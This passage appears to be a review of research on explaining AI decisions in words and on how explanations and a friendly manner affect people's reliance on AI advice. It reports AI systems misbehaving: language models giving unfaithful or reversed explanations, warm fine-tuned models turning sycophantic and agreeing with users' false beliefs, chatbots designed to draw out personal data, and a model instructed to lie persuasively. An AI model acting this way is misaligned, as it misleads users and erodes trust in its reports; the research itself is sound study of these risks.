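The wording can come from a fixed template, from a language model that rewrites the output of an XAI method, or from a language model that explains its own answer. Each can go wrong in its own way, even in the simple "seven" example:

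| Source of the words | Possible sentence | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Template | "The part that helped most was: the middle." | The wording would be the same if the middle were ahead by only 0.01. |
| Language model rewriting LIME's output | "The system recognised 'seven' from the middle of the word, which you pronounced clearly." | LIME provides no information about clear pronunciation. |
| Language model explaining its own answer | "I recognised 'seven' from the 's' at the start." | The "s" made little difference. |

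A template is a sentence with gaps for the details. Gloria's prepared lines were close to this. TalkToModel, a text system from 2023, uses a language model to turn the user's question into a structured query, then fills in templates with the result. Bokstaller, Altheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability*, credit such templates with reducing the risk of invented answers. But designers have to foresee every situation. A line saying which part "helped most" would be false if every part counted against the answer, and if a user asks something unexpected, the system may correctly answer a different question.

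Language models produce more varied sentences than templates. *XAgent* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) combines the two. Its system first fills in a template and then passes it to the Llama 2 model with the instruction "Do not add or omit any information". The model still moved a list of options to the wrong place in a sentence and sometimes changed square brackets to round ones, despite an instruction to leave bracketed text alone. These errors are harmless, but they show that a model does not always follow its instructions.

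Other systems give the language model the XAI output directly, without a template. In *Explingo* (2024), GPT-4o turns SHAP values into a short account of the prediction, and a second component grades the result. Van den Bulck and colleagues give a model the three features with the largest SHAP values, the applicant's details, and typical values for successful applicants. The model then writes a connected story about the decision, which people tend to find easier to follow than raw values.

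The more serious risk is that the model gives a plausible reason whether or not the XAI scores support it. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a language model that explained why a borrower was high-risk by citing their age, income, home ownership and plan to start a venture. The XAI scores in its prompt showed that age, income and the venture had all *lowered* the risk. Three of the four statements the researchers could check were therefore the wrong way round, and the model never mentioned the size of the loan, which had raised the risk. This is one case, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

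Mistakes like this may also affect some groups more than others. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about loans, jobs and education, using 100 cases from each of four datasets. Certain details in an application prompted false but plausible statements, and those details were more common in some social groups. A more faithful model removed these differences in accuracy. When the prompt disclosed a characteristic such as sex or race, models also gave some groups less explanation or described them more negatively. These groups had faced discrimination or were linked by stereotypes with poor results in the field. Withholding the characteristic mostly solved this problem, but not the differences in accuracy.

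Software can catch some errors before the user sees them. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker that extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the finished text and compares them with the SHAP output. It sends any mismatch back for rewriting, so it should catch the reversals in the loan example. It would be less useful against statements that have no rank, direction or value to compare, such as the remark about clear pronunciation or a cause added by the language model. For example, SHAP can show that a long loan counted against an applicant but not why long loans are risky, and the language model may add a reason that isn't in the SHAP output.

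When a language model explains its own answer, there is usually no XAI output to check the words against. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) imagine a user, David, who asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that it preferred family-friendly parks because he is travelling with a child and likes the outdoors. David can't tell whether his preferences led to the recommendation or whether the assistant put the reason together afterwards. Ordinary chatbots explain themselves this way whenever a user asks "Why?", and researchers have developed separate tests of whether such explanations are faithful.

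### Systems that answer follow-up questions

A conversational XAI interface lets users ask for explanations of a model and receive them in dialogue. Participants in Augsburg wanted something like this when they asked to put questions to the system. The main design problem is matching a question in everyday language to an XAI method that can answer it.

XAgent compares each question with a bank of known ones. If it finds no good match, it offers the five most similar questions and lets the user choose. This approach needs a lot of preparation for each new subject, and it works poorly for follow-ups such as "And what about the other one?"

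More recent systems let a language model choose the method. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SimXAI*, give a model descriptions of 11 functions, including one for "why", one for "why not" and one for "what if". If a user asks what would happen with a shorter loan, the process goes like this:

1. The language model selects the "what if" function.
2. It looks for the details of the loan earlier in the conversation, and asks the user for anything that is missing.
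3. Ordinary code runs the function on the loan model.
4. The language model puts the result into a sentence.

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) divides the work in the same way, so that the language model never has to produce the values itself and is less likely to invent explanations. *Explainability Assistant* (2026), a similar system for models of energy consumption, also keeps private data from the company that provides the language model. It sends the company only the question, descriptions of the functions and, if needed, a summary of the results.

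An assistant can make a mistake either in choosing a function or in wording the result. In tests on invented conversations about sentiment analysis, SimXAI chose the right function 92.5% of the time. In a separate test with correct function outputs, its wording was true to them 93.6% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, both steps go right in 0.925 × 0.936 = 87% of cases, so about one answer in eight has a fault. The result for heart rate conversations is similar (0.96 × 0.915 = 88%). The tests used only 71 questions. They also used a small language model with 8 billion parameters, so a larger current model would probably do better. These figures exclude errors in the XAI method itself, such as a LIME estimate of 0.20 when the true score is 0.05, which an assistant could still report perfectly.

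Users also ask about the explanations themselves, for example what the colours mean. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, trained a model to answer free-form questions about LIME, SHAP and similar methods. Few real conversations were available for training, so the model generated its own, and a second program removed answers that looked false. That program judged 79.5% of test sentences correctly, so some false statements probably stayed in the training data.

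Designers disagree about what to do when a system lacks a reliable answer. For questions about terminology, XAgent's developers "favor an inaccurate answer over getting no answer at all", to keep the conversation going. In *RIXA*, Becker, Schwall and colleagues instead want their system to tell users when something is unknown. A user who asks about an XAI method probably can't spot a wrong definition, which is a good reason to prefer RIXA's policy.

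A correct answer can still mislead if the user reads too much into it. Someone who hears that the middle of "seven" mattered most may conclude that the recogniser always relies on the middle of a word, although the LIME explanation applies to only one recording. *Explanation Navigator* aims to correct such misreadings through further conversation.

### Speaking and pointing

Spoken explanations need to be shorter than written ones, because a listener can't go back over a sentence. Mathur and Desai describe Margaret, a 72-year-old who asks her health app why it recommends seeing a doctor. It lists fatigue on five of the last seven days, an average blood pressure of 142/91 over two weeks and a medication score of 61%. She reads this twice, is still confused, and doesn't mention it at her next appointment. The figures would be even harder to follow if she heard them only once. Mathur and Desai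 suggest spreading the explanation over several turns and inviting questions. Margaret is a composite based on earlier research, so her story illustrates the problem but doesn't test their suggestion.

Speech has the advantage of leaving the eyes free. A user can look at a spectrogram while listening to a comment about it, but has to look back and forth to read the comment in a separate window.

An assistant that points at the right moment can say "this part" instead of having to describe the place, for example as "the green area a third of the way across, near the top".

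The assistant also needs information about what is on the screen and where. RIXA shows charts beside a chat window and gives its language model the content and position of each chart. Users can ask about a chart or have the system zoom in on it. Bokstaller and colleagues also wanted their chatbot, which explains predictions about battery health, to refer to the SHAP chart on display. Neither system needs a human-like character to refer to charts.

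A gesture shows where to look but not how much that part matters. A hand pointing to the "ev" looks the same whether the weight of the "ev" is 0.60 or 0.16. If the weights stay on the screen while the assistant speaks, the user can check how much "mainly" means.

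## Do explanations in words help people judge when the assistant is right?

A user can like a well-worded explanation and still be no better at spotting a wrong answer. Experiments on explanations measure trust, reliance, satisfaction (whether the user finds the explanation clear and useful), and understanding (whether the user knows more about how the model works, or only feels that they do). A gain in one of these four outcomes is easy to mistake for a gain in another.

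Only appropriate reliance, which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice, shows whether people can judge when the assistant is right. For example, a friendly paragraph might explain that an applicant's income had the most influence on a model's loan recommendation. A reader might like the paragraph, understand it and trust the model more, but still approve a loan that the model was wrong to recommend.

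### Ten loan applications

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) measured all four outcomes. They asked 306 people to decide whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants saw 11 details about each applicant, such as income, loan amount and credit history. They first decided alone, then saw a model's recommendation and could change their decision. Each correct decision earned them a £0.05 bonus.

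The researchers chose the applications so that the model was right about seven of the ten. In a pilot, 20 people without advice got about 60% right. The model's advice was therefore usually worth following, but it was wrong often enough that people had reason to check it.

Each of the five groups had 61 or 62 people:

- No explanation: participants saw only the recommendation.
- Dashboard: they could also open the results of five XAI methods, including SHAP values, a counterfactual and a tool for trying out changes to the application.
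- Conversation: they got the same results from a chatbot with buttons and prepared messages.
- Guided conversation: the chatbot also directed them to the three details that had mattered most in their own decision.
- Language model: they typed questions to GPT-4, which ran the XAI methods and described the results in its own words.

| Group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | Correct final decisions |
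|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76% | 70% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% | 29% | 65% |
| Conversation | 90% | 87% | 23% | 67% |
| Guided conversation | 85% | 85% | 26% | 64% |
| Language model | 87% | 93% | 11% | 63% |

He and colleagues report the last two columns. The first two follow from their figures for accuracy and for how often each group agreed with the model. Let r be the number of right recommendations that an average participant followed, and w the number of wrong ones. In the language-model group, people agreed with the model on 8.9 applications out of ten and decided 6.3 correctly:

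- r + w = 8.9
- r + (3 − w) = 6.3

Solving these gives r = 6.1 out of 7 and w = 2.8 out of 3. The published averages are rounded, so the percentages could be off by up to two points.

All four kinds of explanation made people agree with the model more, whether it was right or wrong. People without explanations followed 70% of the wrong advice, and those who used the language model followed 93%. The three bad recommendations may have been unusually tempting, so the gap between the first two columns within a group doesn't mean much by itself. But all the groups saw the same ten applications, so comparisons between groups are fair in this respect.

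The third column is a stricter measure of over-reliance because it counts only cases where the participant first chose correctly and the model then disagreed. People without explanations kept their correct answer 57% of the time, and all four groups with explanations kept theirs significantly less often. The published averages and standard deviations give an effect of about d = 0.6 for the dashboard and 1.2 for the language model. The language-model group also did significantly worse than the dashboard group (d = 0.5), while the difference between the dashboard and the ordinary conversation was small and could be chance. Since the model was wrong only three times, each person's score is based on at most three decisions.

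The ordinary conversation also helped people accept good advice. When their first choice was wrong and the model was right, people switched to its answer 60% of the time with the conversation, compared with 35% without explanations. No other version produced a significant gain. But the conversation led people to accept bad advice too, and final accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. No group reached the 70% that people would have scored by following every recommendation.

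### What the abstract says about understanding and trust

According to the abstract, the conversational interface "can bring about a better understanding" and higher trust than the dashboard. The introduction calls the improvements over the dashboard "limited", which is closer to the data. Neither of the button-based chatbots produced significantly better understanding than the dashboard. On one of three trust scales, which asks how understandable and predictable the system is, people with a dashboard or a button-based chatbot gave higher ratings than people without explanations, but the dashboard and these chatbots did not differ significantly from each other. The groups that received explanations gave them similar ratings for completeness, coherence, clarity and usefulness.

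The language-model group did worst on an objective test of understanding, which compared the three details participants named as most important with the model's ranking. The group also gave slightly lower trust ratings than the other groups with explanations, though the difference could be due to chance.

It is less clear that the language model's fluent wording caused the extra over-reliance. He and colleagues added the language model group after registering their plan and recruited its members separately, so they did not randomly assign people between it and the other groups. Its members also looked at different explanations. They opened a chart of how one detail affects creditworthiness in general fewer than four times each, compared with about 14 times for users of the button-based chatbots. Some people also asked the language model whether the applicant was creditworthy. If its answer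 matched the recommendation, they may have treated it as a second opinion.

### Did people only think they understood?

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, a term from the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil for people's belief that they understand how something works better than they do. Many people feel that they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. Similarly, someone who has looked at several charts about a loan model may feel that they know how it works and stop looking for mistakes.

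Some of the data fit this diagnosis. Participants who felt they understood the important details better were less likely to keep a correct answer when given wrong advice (a correlation of −0.29). So were participants who found the explanations more useful, with about the same correlation. But an illusion of understanding is a gap between felt and actual understanding, which the researchers did not measure directly.

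Their test of actual understanding gives mixed evidence that false confidence is the problem. If it were, people who knew more about the model should have been better at resisting its mistakes, but people who scored higher on the test also kept fewer correct answers (−0.30). This may partly reflect a flaw in the test, because someone who simply adopted the model's view of what mattered would get a high score. However, the language-model group had the lowest scores and the most over-reliance, as expected if false confidence were the problem.

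A simpler possibility is that an explanation works as an argument for the recommendation, which people can find convincing without overestimating how well they understand the model. To tell these accounts apart, researchers could ask people to rate their understanding before and after predicting the model's decisions on new applications. A drop in ratings would favour an illusion of understanding if people also began to reject more bad advice, and persuasion if they kept following it.

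### What follow-up questions can teach

Zhang and colleagues had better results with the model they trained to answer questions about XAI methods. Their 60 participants saw five images and explanations of how three image classifiers had labelled them. The classifiers all gave the same labels, so participants had to use the explanations to choose the classifier they expected to be most accurate on new images.

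Twenty people then asked the trained model questions about one classifier's explanation. Another 20 asked the original version of the same model, LLaVA-1.5, and the rest reread the explanation for 15 minutes. Everyone then repeated the test. These are the averages over the four XAI methods in the experiment:

| Group | Chose correctly before | Chose correctly after | Change in trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
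| Trained model | 46% | 67% | +0.88 |
| Original model | 46% | 54% | +0.30 |
| Rereading | 45% | 47% | +0.03 |

Guessing would give 33%. People who talked with the trained model improved more than the others, so answers to their own questions seem to have taught them something that rereading did not. Each combination of group and XAI method had only five people, so the experiment can't show which methods benefit most from conversation.

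The trust ratings were about the explanation methods, and it's unclear whether they should have risen. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose images for which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible explanations, which let them test whether people could read the explanations. But they acknowledge that explanations don't always reflect how a classifier works or help people choose between classifiers. Someone who trusted these methods more could be misled by a sensible-looking explanation from a poor classifier. The trained model also made mistakes. In a sample of 30 of its answers, human raters judged about five in six to be factually correct.

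These results don't conflict with the loan experiment, because Zhang and colleagues' participants compared three classifiers and received no advice that they could wrongly follow. Knowing what the colours on an image mean is useful, but it may not help someone decide whether to believe a particular label.

### Reasons with little in them

An explanation may also sway people even when it tells them nothing. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and others, a researcher asked people at a library copying machine to let her go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. But 93% agreed when she said "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new.

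Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea with a nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but it recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, for example that the app needed personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw real ones, which mentioned things like calorie needs and how certain the system was.

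Two of the ten people who saw no explanation agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Nobody without an explanation chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. With groups this small, a difference between zero and four could be due to chance (p = .09 on an exact test).

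The empty explanations also had more content than Langer's. One included the claim that users would "reach the best result with the recommendation" because the algorithm had calculated it. The mention of the algorithm is an empty reason, but anyone who believed the claim about the result would have a good reason to choose the salad. The four people who chose the salad after an empty explanation said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. A cleaner test would give all three groups the same promise about the result.

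People don't accept every explanation, however. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed participants explanations from an image classifier. Participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy when the explanations made little sense to a human. An explanation can therefore lower people's opinion of a system as well as raise it. The lower opinion can be undeserved, because a classifier can be accurate for reasons that look strange to people.

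A short explanation can also have little effect. In their Reddit experiment, Mao and colleagues showed about half the participants a panel headed "Why this analysis", which briefly explained the assistant's output. The panel did not reliably change how intelligent, able, honest or well-meaning the assistant seemed. The estimated effect on perceived intelligence was −0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from about −0.28 to 0.20, so a large gain is unlikely. Ratings of how well-meaning the assistant seemed rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, but the increase was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

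A quarter of the people who had the panel on their screen later said the assistant had given no explanation, so part of the problem may be that they overlooked the panel. Because the researchers had checked that the assistant's outputs were accurate, the experiment couldn't show whether an explanation helps people notice mistakes.

### The same evidence in a friendlier tone

The effect of an explanation also depends on how the assistant words it. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) showed 140 older adults in the United States illustrated stories about Arthur, who lives alone, and his voice assistant, Robin. Robin reminded Arthur of a chore or warned him of a danger, then explained why by citing either something Arthur had said before or data from sensors in his home.

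Each participant heard one of four versions of Robin: agreeable, blunt, enthusiastic or terse. All four cited the same facts in the same synthetic voice. When the bin was full, for example, the agreeable Robin added, "I thought a reminder while you are nearby might be helpful," and the blunt one said, "Take it out now."

People rated the agreeable version higher than the blunt one for trust, likeability, empathy, satisfaction with the explanation, and willingness to adopt and rely on the assistant. They did not rate it as more intelligent. Sensor data also brought slightly higher ratings than past conversations on five of the seven measures, including trust, which was 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale.

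The effect of citing sensors depended partly on Robin's manner. With the terse Robin, trust was 0.31 points higher when the explanation cited sensors, but with the enthusiastic Robin, it was 0.03 points lower. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant. The enthusiastic manner may have distracted people from the evidence, or people may have found that sensor readings suited terse sentences better.

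This experiment measured reliance with a questionnaire. Participants watched Arthur and made no decisions of their own, and Robin was never wrong. The results do show that people can be more satisfied with one explanation than another, and trust the assistant more, even when both give the same facts. Higher ratings are therefore poor evidence that an explanation has given people better grounds for a decision.

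### Explanations inside a chatbot's answer

Most people now encounter explanations from ordinary chatbots, which tend to add supporting details to their answers without being asked. These details give reasons to believe the answer, but they may not faithfully explain how the chatbot reached it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether such details help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

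In one experiment, 308 people in the United States each received eight difficult factual questions with answers attributed to an imaginary model called Theta. The answers actually came from ChatGPT and were right half the time. Some had an explanation, some had links to three sources, and some had both or neither.

| What Theta gave | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
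| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot could answer correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more likely.

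Participants agreed more with both right and wrong answers when Theta explained them. When the explanation had no sources, they rated how well Theta had justified its answer at an average of 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so they evidently couldn't tell the difference. An explanation also reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65% to 28%. This is a problem for conversational XAI because an explanation that satisfies people can stop them from asking the question that would expose a mistake.

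Explanations can increase over-reliance and still make people's final answers more accurate. Suppose an assistant is right in a share p of cases, and people react to its explanations as they did to Theta's. Adding explanations raises the percentage of correct final answers by 11.0 × p points, because people accept more right answers, and lowers it by 4.6 × (1 − p) points, because they also accept more wrong ones. The gain exceeds the loss when p is above 0.29. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, people's accuracy would rise from 63% to 72%, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer. They would do better because they deferred to the assistant more often, although they would catch fewer of its mistakes.

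### Contradictions and sources

In three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers, ChatGPT had contradicted itself, which gave people a clue that the answer was wrong. In one, it wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

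This suggests that an explanation can help people spot a mistake when it contradicts itself. But Kim and colleagues did not create the contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, so part of the difference may come from those questions. Even when the explanation contradicted itself, people still accepted about seven wrong answers in ten.

Sources were the only addition that raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. People who clicked on a source were right more often when Theta was wrong (37% against 24%). But they chose to click, so they may have been more careful or doubtful to begin with. The links were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which users can't take for granted.

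Of the 308 participants, 189 did not click on a single source. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, found something similar when 20 students used Microsoft's Copilot to research a food and plan a trip. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but the students didn't feel they needed to check them. When they did check facts, they often used the same sources as Copilot. An unread source can thus work like an empty explanation, making an answer seem more trustworthy because someone could check it.

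### The cost of checking

The best case for explanations is that they can make an answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), starts from the observation that tasks and explanations vary widely in how much mental effort they take. Earlier experiments had mostly failed to find that explanations reduce over-reliance, but Vasconcelos and colleagues present evidence that explanations can, even when nothing forces people to think about them.

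Finding the exit of a maze, for example, may take several minutes, but if an assistant explains its answer by drawing the route, the user can see in a few seconds whether the line crosses a wall. If the assistant only described which corridors had most influenced its choice, the user would still have to solve the maze to know whether the answer was right.

One way to express the argument is that people check an answer when

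(1 − p) × V > c

Whether a user checks an answer depends on how likely they think the assistant is to be right, how much avoiding a mistake is worth to them, and how long checking takes. Suppose someone thinks the assistant is right 80% of the time and would spend ten minutes to avoid a mistake. Checking is then worth up to 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes of their time. They will accept the answer unchecked if checking takes five minutes, but they will check it if an explanation cuts that to one minute.

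But the explanation may also make the user more confident. If it sounds convincing enough to raise p to 95%, a check is worth only half a minute, so the user won't do even a one-minute check. The same explanation can therefore make checking easier but less likely. This could be why explanations reduce over-reliance in some experiments and increase it in others.

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. On their view, it doesn't matter much whether people can interpret the explanation or follow the AI's reasoning. They also argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation, so explanations will rarely help a person and an AI make better decisions together than either would alone.

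Later results fit this argument fairly well. In the loan experiment, SHAP values showed which details had influenced the model, but people could not use them to check whether the applicant was creditworthy. With more explanation, people agreed with the model more often, but their accuracy did not reliably improve. Theta's explanation about Brazil, by contrast, contained two numbers that anyone could compare. Checking a source took longer. Participants spent about two minutes on a question when they clicked on a source and one minute when they didn't, and about three-quarters of the time they didn't open any sources.

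Neither team set out to vary how much effort checking takes, so none of this is a direct test. A test with Theta could give everyone the same answers and sources, but show half the participants the relevant sentence from each source beside the answer. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, that half should reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

### When words help

Explanations can help people judge an answer only if they tend to look different when the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues chose images that ensured this difference. ChatGPT created one by accident when it contradicted itself. If it had left out the population figures, or invented some that fitted its answer, the explanation would have read more smoothly but given no clue that the answer was wrong. Better writing can therefore make an explanation less useful, unless the model's answers improve as well.

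The user also has to be able to recognise the difference. Most people can see that 213 million is less than two-thirds of 430 million, but few would notice a wrong drug dose in an equally clear explanation. A link to the official dosing table might help someone without medical knowledge more than three sentences of reasoning about the dose.

People must also have enough reason to check. In the loan study, participants earned five pence for each correct decision, and Kim and colleagues paid a fixed fee regardless of accuracy. A person choosing a mortgage has much more reason to open a source or compare two numbers. Explanations might reduce over-reliance more in such cases, but only if they contain something to check.

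The right content for an explanation depends on what the user has to judge. A user deciding whether two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil needs evidence about Brazil, whether or not the model used it. But a user needs to know what the model relied on to judge whether it is treating a loan applicant sensibly. If the model based its decision on the applicant's postcode, a plausible story about income is worse than no explanation.

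## When does a human-like manner produce too much trust, and what reduces it?

A human-like manner can lead to over-trust in two ways. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, and its user expects exactly that. A friendlier voice might lead the user to expect 90%, even though the assistant is no more reliable. Alternatively, retraining the assistant to be friendlier might lower its accuracy to 70%, which would leave the user 10 points too optimistic even if their trust hadn't changed. A trust questionnaire would not detect this drop in accuracy, though it would detect the rise in trust in the first case.

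### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether friendliness makes language models less accurate. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the new replies, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of the desired behaviour.

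Each model answered the same questions before and after this training. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions made more errors on all four:

| Test | Subject | Rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |

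The researchers estimated an average rise of 7.43 points after controlling for differences between models and tasks. Their abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any average in the table, so that range can only describe particular models or conditions.

The gap in errors between the warm and original models widened when users revealed something about themselves. In one example, a user writes that they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one says it is sorry to hear that and agrees. When users stated a false belief along with their question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was largest, at 11.9 points, for users who said they were sad, one of the groups a warm assistant is meant to help. It was only 5.2 points for users who expressed admiration for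 the model.

Standard benchmarks would probably have missed the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals in mathematics and in refusing harmful requests, and only the smallest did worse on a broad knowledge test. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style. The error rates of these cold models were at most 3 points higher than those of the originals, and some were lower. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the errors. They suggest that people often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, so a model that learns warm language from human writing may also learn to avoid disagreement.

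Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this conclusion. They argue that a fair comparison needs a model trained on the same conversations with the replies left as they were. They fine-tuned three small models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on a larger set of conversations from the same source. Averaging their published scores over the three models gives these losses:

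| Test | Accuracy lost with original replies | Accuracy lost with warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 7.0 points | 5.7 points |
| TriviaQA | 7.0 points | 6.7 points |
| MedQA | 5.0 points | 5.3 points |

Training on the original replies did as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of this damage to a mismatch between the long chats used for training and the mainly short factual questions used for testing.

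This doesn't explain why the cold models, which learned from the same chats, lost little. Cold, concise replies may look more like answers to factual questions, so cold training may have reduced the mismatch as well as the warmth. Model size may also matter, since Shi and colleagues trained only small models, and in the earlier experiments only the smallest model lost general knowledge.

Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that a warm model may be less likely to stick to the right answer under pressure, even if it can give that answer. They built a second training set that was closer to the tests, and this time the models kept nearly all their factual accuracy. But when every reply in the set was warm, the three models' scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it gives to a neutral question. When the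 tone depended on the subject, with firm replies to false claims and warm ones to people in distress, one model gained 20 points and the others lost 8 and 6.

Two papers suggest other causes. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines models' internal representations of warmth and of compliance with harmful requests. If the two representations are close, training that strengthens one will also strengthen the other. They were close in a Llama model but not in Mistral and Qwen models, so this could explain only some cases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the pressure during training to the rubric, the written criteria a judge uses to grade a model's replies. If that is right, developers could keep the warmth and change what they reward.

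### Following a friendly assistant's wrong advice

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether people rely more on a chatbot when its manner is warmer but its answers are the same. They gave 199 people six difficult questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. The chatbot suggested the right answer to three and a wrong answer to the other three. The warm version began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

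When the chatbot was wrong, people using the warm version were more likely to choose its answer (p = .030). Their odds of agreeing were about twice as high, which would raise a 50% chance of agreeing to 67%. But they did not answer significantly fewer of these questions correctly, perhaps because people who rejected the neutral chatbot's answer often picked another wrong option.

The researchers treat this as evidence that warmth increases over-reliance, but the evidence is fairly weak. The odds of agreeing with right answers were also nearly twice as high with the warm version (p = .057), so warmth may have made people agree more whether the answer was right or wrong. The over-reliance result was the only significant one among several tests of warmth. The analysis also controlled for trust in chatbots, which participants rated after using one. If the warm manner changed that rating, controlling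 for it would distort the estimate of warmth's effect.

The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answers. Checking seemed to be a personal habit, since 82 participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never did. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. They did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, as one would expect if they trusted every answer about equally.

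A change of manner can also raise trust while lowering the quality of advice. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) compared an extroverted AI adviser with a conscientious one. The extroverted adviser gave worse guidance, but people were more interested in using it. Participants whose preferences both advisers had identified successfully also felt more emotional trust in the extroverted one. Some described it as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as analytical but less confident. Only 31 people answered the final questions about the two personalities.

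In other experiments, the assistant's friendliness is part of a deliberate attempt to persuade. Jones and colleagues found that people without feedback often followed models that were consistently wrong. In their first experiment, they told the model to build rapport, keep the tone casual and lie if that made its case more convincing. Ordinary assistants don't have such instructions, so people may follow their mistakes less often.

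### Telling an assistant private things

Telling an assistant something private is also a form of reliance, because the user depends on whoever runs it to keep the information safe. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to talk with either ordinary chatbots or ones that tried to collect personal information. The chatbots that tried to collect it obtained significantly more. A supportive manner that invited people to share in return was especially effective, yet in many respects people saw hardly more risk in it than in an ordinary chatbot. Their sense of risk didn't reliably reflect how much they disclosed. The supportive chatbots also asked for information, so comparing them with ordinary ones doesn't isolate the effect of a friendly manner.

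Records of real ChatGPT conversations show a smaller difference. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), users revealed personal data in 26% of turns when the system behaved in a human-like way and in 20% when it did not. But they did so in more than 35% of turns when using ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18% to 20% when using it as an adviser or assistant. Companion conversations also contained more human-like behaviour, so people may have revealed more because of what they were talking about, and the system's manner may have added little.

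### Children who questioned a friendly agent

A small experiment from October 2026 found no sign that children are especially likely to believe a friendly character. In *Do You Trust It... or Check It?*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) had children aged 8 to 10 play a biology game. At set points, each child read a card and made a judgement, then an AI agent gave a partly wrong suggestion. The child could accept the suggestion, question it or look for evidence. One agent talked like a partner ("Let's take a look together"), another like a tool, and a third switched between the two styles.

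Of the 11 children with valid sessions, only one accepted the flawed suggestion. Five questioned it and three looked for evidence. All four children with the partner-like agent questioned the suggestion, while two with the tool-like agent looked for evidence instead. Liu and colleagues suggest that a sociable agent may encourage children to disagree with it directly. But children who question an agent don't always have good grounds. Of the five who questioned the suggestion, three identified the mistake, one pointed to evidence in the game, and one just had a feeling that something was wrong.

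The study is far too small to show that friendliness helps. The paper reports four children in each group, but its results describe five with the tool-like agent and two with the switching one. The game may have encouraged checking, because it had children decide first and then offered "question" and "seek evidence" as choices. Children don't get these choices when they ask a chatbot for help with homework.

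### Older, lonely and distressed users

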